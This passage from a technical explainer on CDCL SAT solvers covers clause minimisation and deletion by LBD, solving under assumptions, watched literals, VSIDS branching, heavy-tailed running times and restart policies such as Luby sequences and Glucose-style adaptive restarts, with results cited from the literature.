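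The analysis can also continue on earlier levels until only one literal per level remains. This "all-UIP" method is one of the alternatives in Mitchell's primer. It attracted new interest in 2020, when Feng and Bacchus used variants of it to improve the solver CaDiCaL considerably, especially on large planning problems. In *Efficient All-UIP Learned Clause Minimization*, Fleury and Biere (2021) combined it with ordinary minimisation. Their method runs in time proportional to the size of the implication graph, so it needs no cut-off.

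Another approach shortens clauses that the solver has already stored. It makes the literals of a clause false one at a time and propagates after each. If propagation makes another literal of the clause false, that literal is redundant. In the example, a = 1 forces e = 1, so "not e" can be removed. This takes more computation than following reasons already on the trail, so *An Effective Learnt Clause Minimization Approach for CDCL SAT Solvers* applies it only before selected restarts and only to some learned clauses.

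### Deciding which clauses to delete

A solver that learns a clause from every conflict soon has more learned clauses than original ones. The learned clauses fill memory and slow down unit propagation, which has to search through them. Marques Silva and Sakallah measured this by varying the maximum length of the clauses that GRASP could keep from 0 to 100 literals. The number of backtracks kept falling as the limit increased, but the running time fell only until the limit reached about 30 literals and then rose, because the longer clauses added more time than they saved.

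So solvers regularly delete learned clauses, and they need some way to predict which ones will be useful later. The obvious criterion is length. Another is activity, meaning how often a clause has taken part in recent conflicts, but a clause that was useful recently may not be useful again.

Audemard and Simon, in *Predicting Learnt Clauses Quality in Modern SAT Solvers* (2009), found a better criterion by observing MiniSat. They recorded the decision level of each conflict on 199 formulas, most of them industrial, and fitted a straight line to the results for each formula. The line sloped downwards on 167 formulas, so later conflicts tended to occur after fewer decisions. It did not slope downwards for any formula in a family of 13 cryptographic ones. The point where the line would reach zero was a fair estimate of the total number of conflicts MiniSat needed. The estimates were between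 0.9 and 8.3 times the true number, and mostly around 1.4 times. Audemard and Simon concluded that good learned clauses are those that lower the decision level.

Their measure, the "literals blocks distance" (LBD), is the number of different decision levels among the literals of a clause when the solver learns it. Literals from one level form a block that the solver set together and is likely to set together again, so a clause with few blocks needs few decisions before it forces an assignment. The clause (not a or not x) from the example has an LBD of 2, since a belongs to level 1 and x to level 2. Audemard and Simon call clauses with an LBD of 2 "glue clauses" because each attaches one more literal to an existing block, and they named their solver Glucose after them.

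In MiniSat's runs, the average glue clause took part in conflict analysis 1,827 times, compared with 136 times for clauses with an LBD of 4. Clauses with only two literals did even better on average, but they accounted for only 20% of the propagations by learned clauses, compared with 40% for glue clauses. A clause with hundreds of literals can still have a very small LBD, so a limit on length would discard some of the most useful clauses.

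LBD also partly explains why the first UIP works well. Resolving past it can bring new decision levels into the clause but can't remove any, because each reason contains another literal from the same level as the value it forced. So the first UIP gives the lowest LBD of all the UIPs.

With such a measure, a solver can delete many of its learned clauses. Glucose deletes half of them after about 20,000 conflicts and repeats this at slowly growing intervals. Audemard and Simon tested frequent deletion and ranking by LBD in MiniSat, separately and together, on 200 formulas with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The original MiniSat solved 70. With frequent deletion by activity it solved 74, but two fewer unsatisfiable formulas, perhaps because it had deleted clauses that the proofs needed. Ranking by LBD without frequent deletion gave 79, and the combination gave 82, a moderate gain. The complete Glucose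 solver had a larger advantage on 234 industrial formulas, solving 176 against 136 for a MiniSat with a similar restart strategy, but it also included two other changes, one of them to how it chose variables.

*On the Glucose SAT solver*, a later review, describes Glucose's innovations as standard in practical SAT solving. It is less clear how elaborate the deletion rules need to be. Siege, one of the best solvers of the early 2000s, deleted long clauses at random. In 2019, in *Simplifying CDCL Clause Database Reduction*, Jamali and Mitchell replaced the deletion rules of the previous year's competition winner with a much simpler scheme. It still used LBD and activity but didn't sort the clauses, and it performed about as well.

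### Solving under assumptions

Engineers often need to solve a long series of similar formulas. In bounded model checking, they raise the number of steps one at a time, and most of the clauses stay the same. A solver that started over each time would waste time relearning the same facts about the circuit.

Learned clauses remain valid when clauses are added between two questions, because the larger formula implies everything the old one did. Removing a clause may invalidate learned clauses that depend on it. The usual remedy is to solve under assumptions, which MiniSat made popular, according to *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*. An assumption is a literal that has to be true for one question only. The solver treats assumptions as its first decisions, and it never uses decisions as premises when deriving a clause, so everything it learns remains valid when the assumptions change.

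Suppose someone asks whether the original seven-clause formula has a solution with b = 1. The solver makes b = 1 its first decision, runs into the conflict in c4, and learns "not x". At level 0 it then derives x = 0, u = 1 and b = 0, which contradicts the assumption, so it answers that there is no such solution. It can still use "not x" for the next question, which might be whether there is a solution with a = 0. (There is.)

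A clause can be made removable by adding a new variable s that acts as a switch. For example, c2 becomes (not s or not x or z), which works exactly like c2 under the assumption s = 1. Conflict analysis now produces (not s or not x) instead of "not x", because "not s" came in with the removable clause and no later resolution removes it. Every learned clause that depends on c2 therefore contains "not s", unless minimisation shows that the literal is unnecessary. To remove c2, the solver permanently sets s to 0. This makes every clause containing "not s" true, so those clauses no longer have any effect. In bounded model checking, the requirement that the forbidden state occur within k steps gets such a switch, while the clauses that describe the circuit stay in place for the next k.

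If the assumptions can't all hold, the solver can also continue resolving backwards until only assumptions are left. The resulting clause lists a set of them that can't be true together. If each requirement has its own switch, an engineer whose design has no solution gets a list of conflicting requirements, which may be much shorter than the full specification.

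## Watched literals and cheap branching decisions

Learned clauses slow down unit propagation, which already takes more time than any other part of the search. In 2001, Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues reported in *Chaff* that unit propagation usually takes more than 90% of a solver's running time. Their solver, also named Chaff, analysed conflicts in much the same way as GRASP but was ten to a hundred times faster than earlier solvers on difficult formulas from chip design. Its developers attributed the speedup to faster propagation and faster branching decisions rather than to better learning.

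### Noticing that a clause has become unit

The obvious way to detect that a clause has become unit, with one literal unassigned and the rest false, is to count the false literals in every clause. For each literal, the solver stores a list of the clauses that contain it. When the literal becomes false, the solver adds one to the counter of each clause in the list, and when it backtracks, it subtracts one. GRASP and relsat used such counters. In a clause with 100 literals, the first 98 increments lead to no deductions.

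SATO, a 1990s solver developed partly to settle open problems about Latin squares, replaced the counter with two pointers, as Zhang and Stickel (2000) describe in *Implementing the Davis–Putnam Method*. The head pointer starts at the first literal of the clause and the tail pointer at the last. When the literal at the head becomes false, the head moves inwards to the next literal that isn't false, and the tail does the same from the other end. If the two meet, only one literal is left and the clause is unit. The solver can ignore assignments to all other literals. But because it never checks the literals outside the two pointers, they must all be false. If backtracking unassigns one of them, the solver must move the pointer back out.

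Chaff dropped the fixed order. It watches any two literals in each clause that aren't false. When one of them becomes false, the solver searches the clause for another literal that is neither false nor already watched, and watches that one. If there is none, the solver checks the other watched literal. If that literal is true, the clause is already satisfied. If it is unassigned, the clause is unit and the literal must be set to true. If it is false, there is a conflict.

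Here is how the three methods handle the clause (p or q or r or s or t):

| Event | Counter | Head and tail | Watched literals |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | p, t | p, q |
| level 1: r = 0 | 1 | p, t | p, q |
| level 2: p = 0 | 2 | q, t | s, q |
| level 3: t = 0 | 3 | q, s | s, q |
| level 4: q = 0 | 4, so s = 1 | they meet at s, so s = 1 | no replacement for q, so s = 1 |
| jump back to level 2 | 2 | q, t | s, q |

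The counter changes at every assignment that makes a literal false, and again when the solver jumps back. With head and tail pointers, the solver has to attend to the pointers three times while making assignments, and return both to their earlier positions when it jumps back. With watched literals, the solver inspects the clause only twice, when p and q become false, and the jump back requires no work. If the solver later undoes all the assignments and sets p to 0 again, it doesn't have to inspect the clause, because it no longer watches p there.

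The method relies on the invariant that whenever propagation has finished without a conflict, a watched literal can be false only if all the unwatched literals of its clause are false too. While neither watched literal is false, the clause has at least two literals that aren't false, so it can't be unit or in conflict and the solver can ignore it.

Ryan (2004), in *Efficient Algorithms for Clause-Learning SAT Solvers*, explains why backtracking never breaks the invariant. If a watched literal is false, the solver found all the unwatched literals already false when it looked for a replacement, so none of them belongs to a later decision level than the watched one. Backtracking removes whole levels, latest first, and therefore can't unassign an unwatched literal while leaving the watched one false. In a newly learned clause, all the literals are false at the moment of the conflict, so the solver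 has to choose carefully which two to watch. It picks the literal it is about to force and one from the level it is jumping back to.

How much time this saves depends on the length of the clauses. Zhang and Stickel tested several versions of SATO on Latin square problems, without clause learning. On the larger problems, head and tail pointers were between 1.1 and 2 times as fast as counters. The pointers didn't account for all of that gain, because the version with counters also marked clauses that had become true. Leaving out this step roughly doubled the speed of another of their solvers. Most clauses in these problems have only two to four literals, so there were few literals to skip. The difference is larger in solvers that learn long clauses. Mitchell cites experiments in which the same algorithm was, on average, eight times faster with watched literals than with counters.

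### Memory and short clauses

Memory access, rather than arithmetic, limits the speed of unit propagation. According to Ryan, a processor of the early 2000s needed one or two cycles to read a value from its fastest cache, five to ten from the next one, and 50 to 250 from main memory. A Pentium 4 had 512 kilobytes of second-level cache, while a formula with its learned clauses could take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, so the first read from a clause often had to go to main memory. Reading further along the same clause was fast because neighbouring data are loaded together. Visiting fewer clauses therefore saves a lot of time, even if the solver has to read several literals at each visit.

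Lintao Zhang and Sharad Malik, two of Chaff's developers, measured these effects in *Cache performance of SAT solvers* and concluded that cache-friendly data structures are a key part of an efficient solver. Mitchell puts the gain at about a factor of three for Chaff and its contemporary BerkMin over GRASP, relsat and SATO. Multiplying this by the factor of eight would count some of the gain twice, since part of the advantage of watched literals also comes from fewer cache misses.

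Watching saves nothing in a clause with two literals, because both are always watched and the search for a replacement always fails. Such clauses are very common in formulas from circuits, since Tseitin's encoding produces two of them for every two-input AND or OR gate. Ryan found that they made up more than 70% of the clauses in standard bounded model checking benchmarks and more than 90% in processor verification benchmarks. A solver can handle them faster by keeping, for each literal, a list of the other literals that it forces through two-literal clauses. Ryan's solver, siege, goes through these lists before it looks at any longer clause. Conflict analysis then resolves mostly with two-literal reasons, which keeps the learned clause fairly short.

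Many later solvers also store a "blocking" literal, a copy of another literal in the clause, next to each watch list entry. If the blocking literal is true, the clause is true, and the solver doesn't need to fetch it from memory. The solver then keeps watching a false literal, which slightly relaxes the invariant. Backtracking still requires no changes to the watches, because the true literal was assigned at the same decision level as the false one or at an earlier level. *Cache Conscious Data Structures for Boolean Satisfiability Solvers* describes further changes to speed up propagation, and warns that competition for cache and memory can slow parallel solvers dramatically.

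### Choosing the next variable

Designers of DPLL solvers usually wanted each decision to simplify the formula as much as possible. In their 2003 survey, Lynce and Marques-Silva (*An overview of backtrack search satisfiability algorithms*) give the Jeroslow–Wang rule as an example. It chooses the literal l with the highest value of

$$J(l) = \sum_{C \ni l} 2^{-n_C}$$

where the sum covers the clauses C that contain l and are not yet true, and $n_C$ is the number of unassigned literals in C. A clause with two unassigned literals contributes 1/4 and a clause with five contributes 1/32, so the rule favours literals that occur in many short clauses. GRASP offered a simpler rule, which makes true the literal that occurs in the most clauses not yet true.

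Both rules depend on which clauses are currently true. To track this, the solver has to visit clauses after every assignment, which is the work that watched literals avoid. The extra work seemed to bring little benefit, since in tests with GRASP no rule was clearly better than the others and choosing at random did almost as well. Mitchell concludes that rules designed for DPLL don't suit CDCL, not that decisions hardly matter in a solver that learns clauses. The results of Chaff's new rule support his conclusion.

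Moskewicz and colleagues named the rule "variable state independent decaying sum", or VSIDS. Each literal's score starts as the number of clauses that contain it. When the solver learns a clause, it adds one to the score of every literal in the clause, and it periodically divides all scores by a constant. To make a decision, it picks the unassigned literal with the highest score and makes it true. The scores don't depend on which clauses are currently true, so the solver never has to check this.

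In zChaff, a later version of Chaff, an update takes place every 255 decisions, which Ryan says typically amounts to about 64 conflicts. The new score is half the old score plus the number of times the literal has occurred in clauses learned since the last update. Here is an invented example with three literals:

| Literal | Initial score | New occurrences | Score after first update | New occurrences | Score after second update |
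|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| y | 10 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 17.5 |
| z | 4 | 20 | 22 | 2 | 13 |

The solver would branch on x at first, later on z, and finally on y. Without the halving, x would still have the highest score, at 40, compared with 28 for y and 26 for z, even though x has not been involved in any recent conflict.

According to Moskewicz and colleagues, VSIDS made Chaff about ten times faster on all the most difficult problems without slowing it down on any of the simple ones. They judged decision rules by running time alone. A rule that needs fewer decisions can still be slower overall, because each decision may trigger more propagation and the rule itself may be slow to compute. On some difficult formulas, VSIDS took about 10% of Chaff's time, conflict analysis another 10%, and propagation the remaining 80%.

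It is less clear why VSIDS works. Its inventors described it as an attempt to satisfy the most recent learned clauses, which they believed drive the search on hard problems. Ryan wrote, "Clearly, this explains nothing," and proposed instead that VSIDS helps produce clauses that the solver can resolve with one another. A backjump usually leaves most of the trail in place, so one conflict tends to involve many of the same variables as the last. If several recent clauses contain x, VSIDS makes x true. Learned clauses consist of literals that are false at the time of the conflict, so the next one may well contain "not x", and the solver can later resolve it with the clauses that contain x.

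Ryan had some evidence for this. BerkMin picks its decision variable from the most recent learned clause that isn't yet true. Ryan found that allowing clauses with exactly one true literal worked better than insisting on clauses with none, although picking from a clause that is already true would be pointless if the aim were to satisfy clauses. It did matter to avoid making a second literal of the same clause true, because if a new clause contained the negations of both, resolving the two clauses would give a clause that is always true and therefore useless. These findings fit Ryan's account better than the original one, though they rest on the behaviour of a few solvers on benchmark formulas.

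The successors of VSIDS react to conflicts faster:

- BerkMin raises the scores of all variables in the clauses that conflict analysis uses, not only those in the clause it learns, and divides the scores by four instead of two.
- Siege keeps the variables in a list. After each conflict it moves a few variables of the learned clause, for example eight, to the front, and it decides on the first unassigned variable in the list. This takes about 1% of siege's running time.
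- MiniSat keeps one score per variable and lets the scores decay by about 5% after every conflict. Instead of reducing every score, it increases the amount that it adds next time, which produces the same ranking.

Ryan reports that siege needed far fewer decisions with its list than with VSIDS on problems from planning, circuit comparison and bounded model checking. On 100 formulas from processor verification, siege took 434 seconds in total, BerkMin 5,307 and zChaff 7,956. Siege also had faster propagation, so these times don't isolate the effect of the decision rule.

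### Chaff against GRASP and SATO

Moskewicz and colleagues ran Chaff on almost a thousand formulas and compared it with GRASP and SATO. An older standard collection, from the research centre DIMACS, no longer separated the solvers much. Chaff and SATO solved every formula they tried from it within 100 seconds, and GRASP failed on ten. (The comparison left out some DIMACS families on which all three did badly.)

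The differences were much larger on formulas from the verification of microprocessors:

| Family | Formulas | GRASP failed on | SATO failed on | Chaff failed on | Chaff's total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSS 1.0 | 48 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 48 s |
| SSS 1.0a | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 20 s |
| SSS-SAT 1.0 | 100 | not competitive | 32 of 41 tried | 0 | 457 s |
| FVP-UNSAT 1.0 | 4 | 2 of 3 tried | 2 of 3 tried | 0 | 735 s |
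| VLIW-SAT 1.0 | 100 | 19 of 20 tried | 19 of 20 tried | 0 | 3,143 s |

The limit was 1,000 seconds per formula, or 100 seconds for GRASP on the first family and SATO on the second. Of the three solvers, only Chaff solved the five hard unsatisfiable formulas in SSS 1.0 and the first 19 formulas in VLIW-SAT 1.0. Since the other two didn't finish these within the limit, Chaff's exact speedup is unknown. GRASP may also have been at a disadvantage. Its developers had reported better results on some of the SSS 1.0 formulas with randomised restarts, but Moskewicz and colleagues didn't have the settings to reproduce all of them. They argued that Chaff was also much faster than the reported times.

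### Large formulas from bounded model checking

By the time these techniques appeared, engineers had begun to produce much larger formulas. Programs that check the behaviour of circuits over time had traditionally relied on binary decision diagrams, which represent a logical function as a compressed graph. Lintao Zhang (2003), in *Searching for Truth*, notes that these diagrams often outgrew the available memory, which limited the programs' use in industry. In 1999, Armin Biere and colleagues proposed bounded model checking, which uses a SAT solver instead. This method can miss an error that takes more cycles to appear than the engineer allowed for, but many errors appear early.

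Bounded model checking also gave solver developers an endless supply of test formulas, because adding another cycle makes a formula larger. Faster solvers were useful in practice, too. Zhang reports that SAT-based verification tools often spent most of their time in the solver, sometimes several hours on a single formula.

Malik's *Boolean Satisfiability* gives the figures for Chaff's first major success, a check of an industrial processor over 14 clock cycles. The formula had a million variables, or about 70,000 per cycle, and four million clauses containing ten million literals. Chaff made 1.5 million decisions, learned 200,000 clauses and finished in three hours. The learned clauses brought the total to 200 million literals, of which 30 million were left at the end. The original clauses therefore averaged 2.5 literals each, and the learned ones about 950.

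If we assume that every literal becomes false equally often, we can use these numbers to estimate how much watched literals helped. With counters, the average number of clauses to visit per assignment is the number of literals in the formula divided by twice the number of variables, which is five at the start. With watched literals, it is the number of clauses divided by the number of variables, which is four at the start, so there is hardly any gain. By the end, counters would require 15 visits per assignment, and watched literals only a little over four. A learned clause with 950 literals adds as many entries to the watch lists as a clause with three. Watched literals therefore made it practical to keep long clauses, which the solver relied on to avoid repeating its mistakes.

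VSIDS also benefits from fast propagation, because the solver reaches more conflicts per second and every conflict updates the scores. The solver then returns to the same variables repeatedly, and these are the fastest to set again because many clauses have already moved their watches to other literals. A branching rule that counted the clauses not yet satisfied would have cancelled much of this saving, since it would have had to visit the long clauses.

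Large formulas weren't always hard, though. In 2004, Ryan knew of only one public benchmark collection whose formulas had more than 100,000 variables. It came from bounded model checking of an Alpha processor design. Chaff solved these formulas quickly, and the people who produced them blamed their size on an inefficient translation.

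## Restarts and the uneven running times of search

How long a solver takes also depends on luck. If it happens to branch on the right variables first, it may finish almost at once, but the same solver may run for days on the same formula after a slightly different start. In the late 1990s, researchers measured these differences and found that regularly stopping the solver and starting it again was a simple remedy.

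### Heavy tails

In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) changed existing solvers, including relsat and a fast DPLL solver called Satz, only by making them choose at random among variables that the branching rule rated as equally good, or nearly so. They ran a modified solver up to 10,000 times on the same problem, so all the differences in running time came from these random choices. The study extended work begun in *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search* (Gomes, Selman and Crato, 1997).

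One of the problems was to complete a partly filled Latin square, an 11 × 11 grid in which each symbol must occur exactly once in every row and column. Half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. The average running time didn't stabilize even over thousands of runs, because occasionally a run was long enough to shift it. On a school timetabling formula, 80% of the runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, and 5% were unfinished after a million.

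A running time X has a heavy tail if, for large x,

$$P(X > x) \approx C x^{-\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 2$$

where C is a constant. Under a normal distribution, the chance of an extreme value shrinks faster than exponentially. Here, waiting ten times as long only divides the share of unfinished runs by $10^\alpha$. The variance is infinite, and if α is at most 1, so is the mean. (A complete solver can't really run forever, since it eventually runs out of assignments to try. But for problems of realistic size, that point lies far beyond any time limit.)

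The table shows the α that Gomes and colleagues estimated for each problem. It also shows what share of the runs unfinished at a given time would, with that α, still be unfinished after ten times as long.

| Problem | α | Still unfinished after ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Latin square, order 11, 30% filled | 0.47 | 34% |
| Latin square, order 15, 30% filled | 0.32 | 48% |
| Latin square, order 15, 40% filled | 0.15 | 70% |
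| Latin square, order 30, 55% filled | 0.39 | 41% |
| School timetabling | 0.22 | 60% |
| Planning deliveries, with Satz | 0.36 | 44% |
| Planning deliveries, with relsat | 0.67 | 21% |
| Assigning processor registers | 0.10 | 79% |

Every value is below 1. On the delivery problem, relsat's tail is lighter than Satz's. This fits the fact that relsat backjumps and learns clauses, though the two solvers also differ in other ways.

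Gomes and colleagues suggest that these problems have a few critical variables whose values largely determine the rest. In a timetable, once the most awkward lessons have a slot, the others are easy to place. A solver that starts with the critical variables finishes quickly. A solver that makes a bad decision early may have to search an exponentially large part of the tree that contains no solution before it can reverse that decision. All the problems in the table have solutions, and Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tails on problems without solutions, where no choice of values can lead to a quick success.

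### Cutoffs and the Luby sequence

Suppose a run ends after 10 steps with probability 0.1 and after 1,000,000 steps otherwise. Its mean length is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,001 steps. If the solver instead starts afresh after every 10 steps, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, so it needs ten attempts on average, or 100 steps. Restarting also reduces the chance of needing more than 1,000 steps from 0.9 to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

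For any running time X and cutoff c, if the attempts are independent, the mean total is

$$\frac{E[\min(X, c)]}{P(X \le c)}$$

that is, the average cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. The chance that the total exceeds s steps is at most P(X > c) raised to the power s/c, rounded down. This shrinks exponentially, so a fixed cutoff removes a heavy tail completely. Wörz and Lorenz proved that restarts help every algorithm with a "long-tailed" running time, which means roughly that a run that has already lasted very long will almost certainly last a good while longer.

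The cutoff has to be right, though. In the example, a cutoff of 9 steps would mean that the solver never finished, and a cutoff of 1,000 would give a mean of 9,010 steps. Gomes and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran Satz on a large delivery problem:

| Cutoff (backtracks) | Attempts that succeed | Mean total backtracks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
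| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

With the best cutoff, more than 99% of attempts fail, but the solver takes an average of 95 seconds, compared with 108 minutes for the original Satz. On a formula about building a 3-bit adder from 32 gates, restarts cut the time from more than 24 hours to 165 seconds. As far as Gomes and colleagues knew, no backtracking solver had solved that formula before. Restarts helped less on a block-stacking problem without a heavy tail, reducing the time from 30 minutes to 23.

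To choose these cutoffs, Gomes and colleagues ran the solver thousands of times on the same problem where they could, and used trial and error where they couldn't. Someone who wants to solve a formula once can't do that. In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman had published a schedule that requires no knowledge of the distribution. The lengths of its runs are

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, …

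After the 4, the same seven lengths repeat, followed by an 8. Whenever the solver has completed two runs of the same length since the last longer one, the next run is twice as long. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved that if the best fixed cutoff takes ℓ steps in total on average, this sequence takes at most on the order of ℓ log ℓ steps on average. They also showed that no single schedule can avoid the logarithmic factor for every distribution of running times.

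The logarithm comes from dividing the time equally among all the lengths. The first 31 runs consist of sixteen of length 1, eight of length 2, four of length 4, two of length 8 and one of length 16, so each length gets 16 steps. After T steps the sequence has used about log₂ T lengths. Some length is at least the best cutoff but less than twice it, and that length receives about 1/log₂ T of the time. In the worked example, the first run that is long enough begins after 64 steps, and the mean total is about 660 steps, which is more than six times the optimum but over a thousand times better than never restarting. Because the longest runs keep getting longer, the solver remains complete, whereas a DPLL solver with a fixed cutoff might never finish on an unsatisfiable formula.

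Gomes and colleagues found that in practice Luby's sequence often took too long to reach useful run lengths. It later became popular in CDCL solvers, usually with every length multiplied by a constant, although Luby's theorem doesn't apply to these solvers.

### What survives a restart

The theorem assumes that every run starts from scratch. But when a CDCL solver restarts, it empties the trail and keeps its learned clauses and variable scores. Most solvers also save each variable's last value (its "phase", true or false) and reuse it when they next branch on that variable, which is called phase saving.

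Phase saving reduces the work a solver loses when it undoes decisions. A backjump may discard decisions that had satisfied an independent part of the formula, and the solver would then have to search for that solution again. With phase saving, it sets the same variables to the same values. The same happens after a restart, and in *Evaluating CDCL Restart Schemes*, Biere and Fröhlich credit phase saving with making frequent restarts worthwhile. When restarting, some solvers even keep the beginning of the trail if they would rebuild it anyway.

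A variable that has never had a value needs a default, and the choice can matter a lot. When Biere and Fröhlich changed the default in their solver Lingeling to false, it solved 13 more competition formulas, all of which could be satisfied by setting every variable to false. The same formulas had been very hard with a more sophisticated rule for choosing the first values.

Because a restart preserves so much, it may not take the solver far. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *A Reinforcement Learning based Reset Policy for CDCL SAT Solvers*, point out that the preserved scores lead the solver back to the region it was already searching. This casts doubt on the idea that restarts rescue a solver from bad early decisions. Li, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers*, add that restarts help even CDCL solvers that make no random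 choices. Restarts also help on unsatisfiable formulas, where Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tails.

Another explanation is that restarts reduce the number of decisions on the trail. Suppose a formula contains (not x or p) and (not x or q), and the solver has decided p = 1, q = 1, x = 1 and r = 1, in that order. Recent conflicts have raised the score of x, but x is still at decision level 3 because the solver decided p and q before the scores changed. After a restart, the solver decides x first, which forces p and q at level 1, and then decides r at level 2. It reaches the same assignment with two decisions instead of four.

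Shorter trails should also lead to better learned clauses. Before the restart, the literals of a clause such as (not p or not q or not r) come from three decision levels, and afterwards from two, so its LBD (the number of levels) falls from 3 to 2. Measurements in the thesis *Machine Learning for SAT Solvers* confirmed that restarts shrink the trail and that this lowers the LBD of learned clauses. The thesis also describes a policy that predicts the LBD of the next clause and restarts if the prediction is too high. It performed about as well as the best existing policies, although restarting too often wastes time on rebuilding the trail. These results are good evidence for restarting on unsatisfiable formulas, because a solver has to derive the empty clause from the clauses it learns. They are weaker evidence for restarting on satisfiable formulas, where a solver can succeed without learning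 anything useful.

### When to restart

Biere and Fröhlich compared restart policies in Lingeling on 300 formulas from the 2014 SAT competition, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The table shows how many formulas Lingeling solved with some of these policies.

| Conflicts between restarts | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 82 | 122 |
| 8 | 49 | 90 | 139 |
| 16 | 56 | 88 | 144 |
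| 64 | 73 | 88 | 161 |
| 256 | 83 | 85 | 168 |
| 512 | 79 | 79 | 158 |
| Luby sequence times 2 (average 17) | 80 | 88 | 168 |
| Adaptive (average 186) | 86 | 95 | 181 |

With fixed intervals, the solver did best on unsatisfiable formulas when it restarted every 8 conflicts, and best on satisfiable ones when it restarted every 256. The choice of interval mattered much more for satisfiable formulas, perhaps because frequent restarts interrupt the solver before it can complete an assignment. The Luby version restarted about as often as the one with a fixed interval of 16, but it solved 24 more satisfiable formulas and the same number of unsatisfiable ones. Its occasional long runs seem to have made up for the many short ones.

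Whether a formula is satisfiable is only a rough guide to the best restart interval. On satisfiable formulas about the hash function SHA, Lingeling solved 13 with an interval of 256 conflicts and none with intervals of 16 or fewer. On unsatisfiable formulas, it solved the most from circuit comparison with an interval of 8 and the most from processor verification with an interval of 64.

The adaptive version uses a rule from Glucose, the solver that introduced LBD. Glucose compares the average LBD of its last 50 learned clauses with the average of all the clauses it has learned. It restarts if the recent average is more than 25% higher and at least 50 conflicts have passed since the last restart. The rule worked well on unsatisfiable formulas but tended to interrupt promising searches on satisfiable ones. A later version therefore postpones the restart if the solver has assigned many more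 variables than usual, since it may be close to a solution.

Biere and Fröhlich replaced Glucose's averages with exponential moving averages, which give more weight to recent clauses. After each conflict, the new average is

$$A_{\text{new}} = \alpha\, g + (1 - \alpha)\, A_{\text{old}}$$

where g is the LBD of the newest clause (this α has nothing to do with heavy tails). The best version used α = 1/32 for the short-term average and 1/16,384 for the long-term one. On average, it waited 186 conflicts between restarts, yet it solved more formulas than the versions with fixed intervals of 128 or 256. So the gain came from restarting at the right moments rather than at the right rate. Choosing the best fixed interval for each family of formulas in hindsight would have solved 180 formulas, one fewer than the adaptive version.

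Modern solvers such as CaDiCaL and Kissat, both from Biere's group, alternate between a mode with frequent restarts, which follows Glucose's rule, and a mode with rare restarts on a Luby schedule. The first mainly helps with unsatisfiable formulas and the second with satisfiable ones, so alternating avoids having to determine in advance which kind a formula is. In the second mode, the solver also takes saved values from the largest conflict-free assignments found so far and tries to extend those assignments. Even with the rare mode, modern solvers may restart hundreds of times a second.

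### Restarts that forget

Running times remain uneven despite all these restarts. In *Revisiting Restarts of CDCL*, Zhang, Chen and Cai (2024) tested Kissat-MAB, which had won the main track of the 2021 SAT competition, on 272 formulas that it could solve within 5,000 seconds. They ran it 100 times on each formula, starting each run with a different random order of the variables. On satisfiable formulas, about a quarter of the runs were at least twice as fast as the standard run, and another quarter took at least twice as long. For a third of these formulas, at least one of the 100 orders made the solver 32 times faster. On unsatisfiable formulas, fewer than 2% of the runs were at least twice as fast.

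That looks much like the pattern of the 1990s, and it suggests that ordinary restarts don't get a solver out of a bad region. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried "cold" restarts, which also erase some of what the solver has kept. They used them sparingly, typically about three times per formula when erasing the variable order, with ordinary restarts in between. Here are the numbers of formulas that Kissat-MAB solved from two competitions of 400 formulas each:

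| Erased at a cold restart | 2020, satisfiable | 2020, unsatisfiable | 2021, satisfiable | 2021, unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original solver) | 151 | 121 | 142 | 147 |
| Variable order | 159 | 122 | 143 | 152 |
| Saved values | 156 | 122 | 142 | 150 |
| Learned clauses | 158 | 109 | 143 | 137 |

Forgetting the order helped a little in both years. Forgetting the learned clauses helped on satisfiable formulas in 2020 but hurt performance badly on unsatisfiable ones, where the solver had to derive those clauses again. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Zhang and colleagues tried ten frequencies for each version and reported the best one, with a single run per formula. Running times on satisfiable formulas remained almost as uneven as before. Performance fell sharply when every restart was cold, so most of the information solvers keep is clearly useful.

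Restarts therefore still seem to help on satisfiable formulas by letting the solver escape bad decisions, while on unsatisfiable ones the more convincing explanation is that they lead to better learned clauses. There are also proofs that restarts can make an exponential difference, but they cover only artificial formulas and simplified solvers.

Li and colleagues constructed satisfiable formulas with log₂ n control variables, all of which must be true in any solution. If the solver sets one of them to false, the rest of the formula contains a parity problem that has no solution and no short resolution proof. The solver in their theorem can choose variables perfectly, but it picks their values at random and undoes only one decision after a conflict. Without restarts, it almost certainly picks a wrong value early on and must complete an exponentially long proof before it can change that value.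 With restarts, it can set the control variables first and restart whenever one is false. For n = 1,024 there are ten control variables, so it succeeds after 1,024 attempts on average. This resembles the restart calculation for DPLL, except that the solver keeps its learned clauses.

Their second theorem concerns unsatisfiable formulas and a more realistic solver that uses VSIDS and phase saving. Early conflicts raise the scores of a large block of variables, and VSIDS keeps the solver working on a hard parity problem in that block. A restart that resets all scores to zero makes the next decisions random. Eventually the solver picks variables from a small set for which every combination of values leads to a conflict by unit propagation alone. The clauses it learns there soon prove the formula unsatisfiable. Ordinary restarts preserve the scores, so this theorem is closer to the cold restarts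 that Zhang and colleagues tested.

Restarts make no difference in models that fix the order of the variables and their values in advance, because the solver makes the same decisions again after restarting. Li and colleagues suspect that restarts matter mainly when a solver's decisions are poor. An idealised CDCL solver that restarts and always makes perfect decisions can match any resolution proof up to a polynomial factor. Whether it could do so without restarts was still an open question in 2020.

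## Portfolios, parallel solving and solvers tuned by AI

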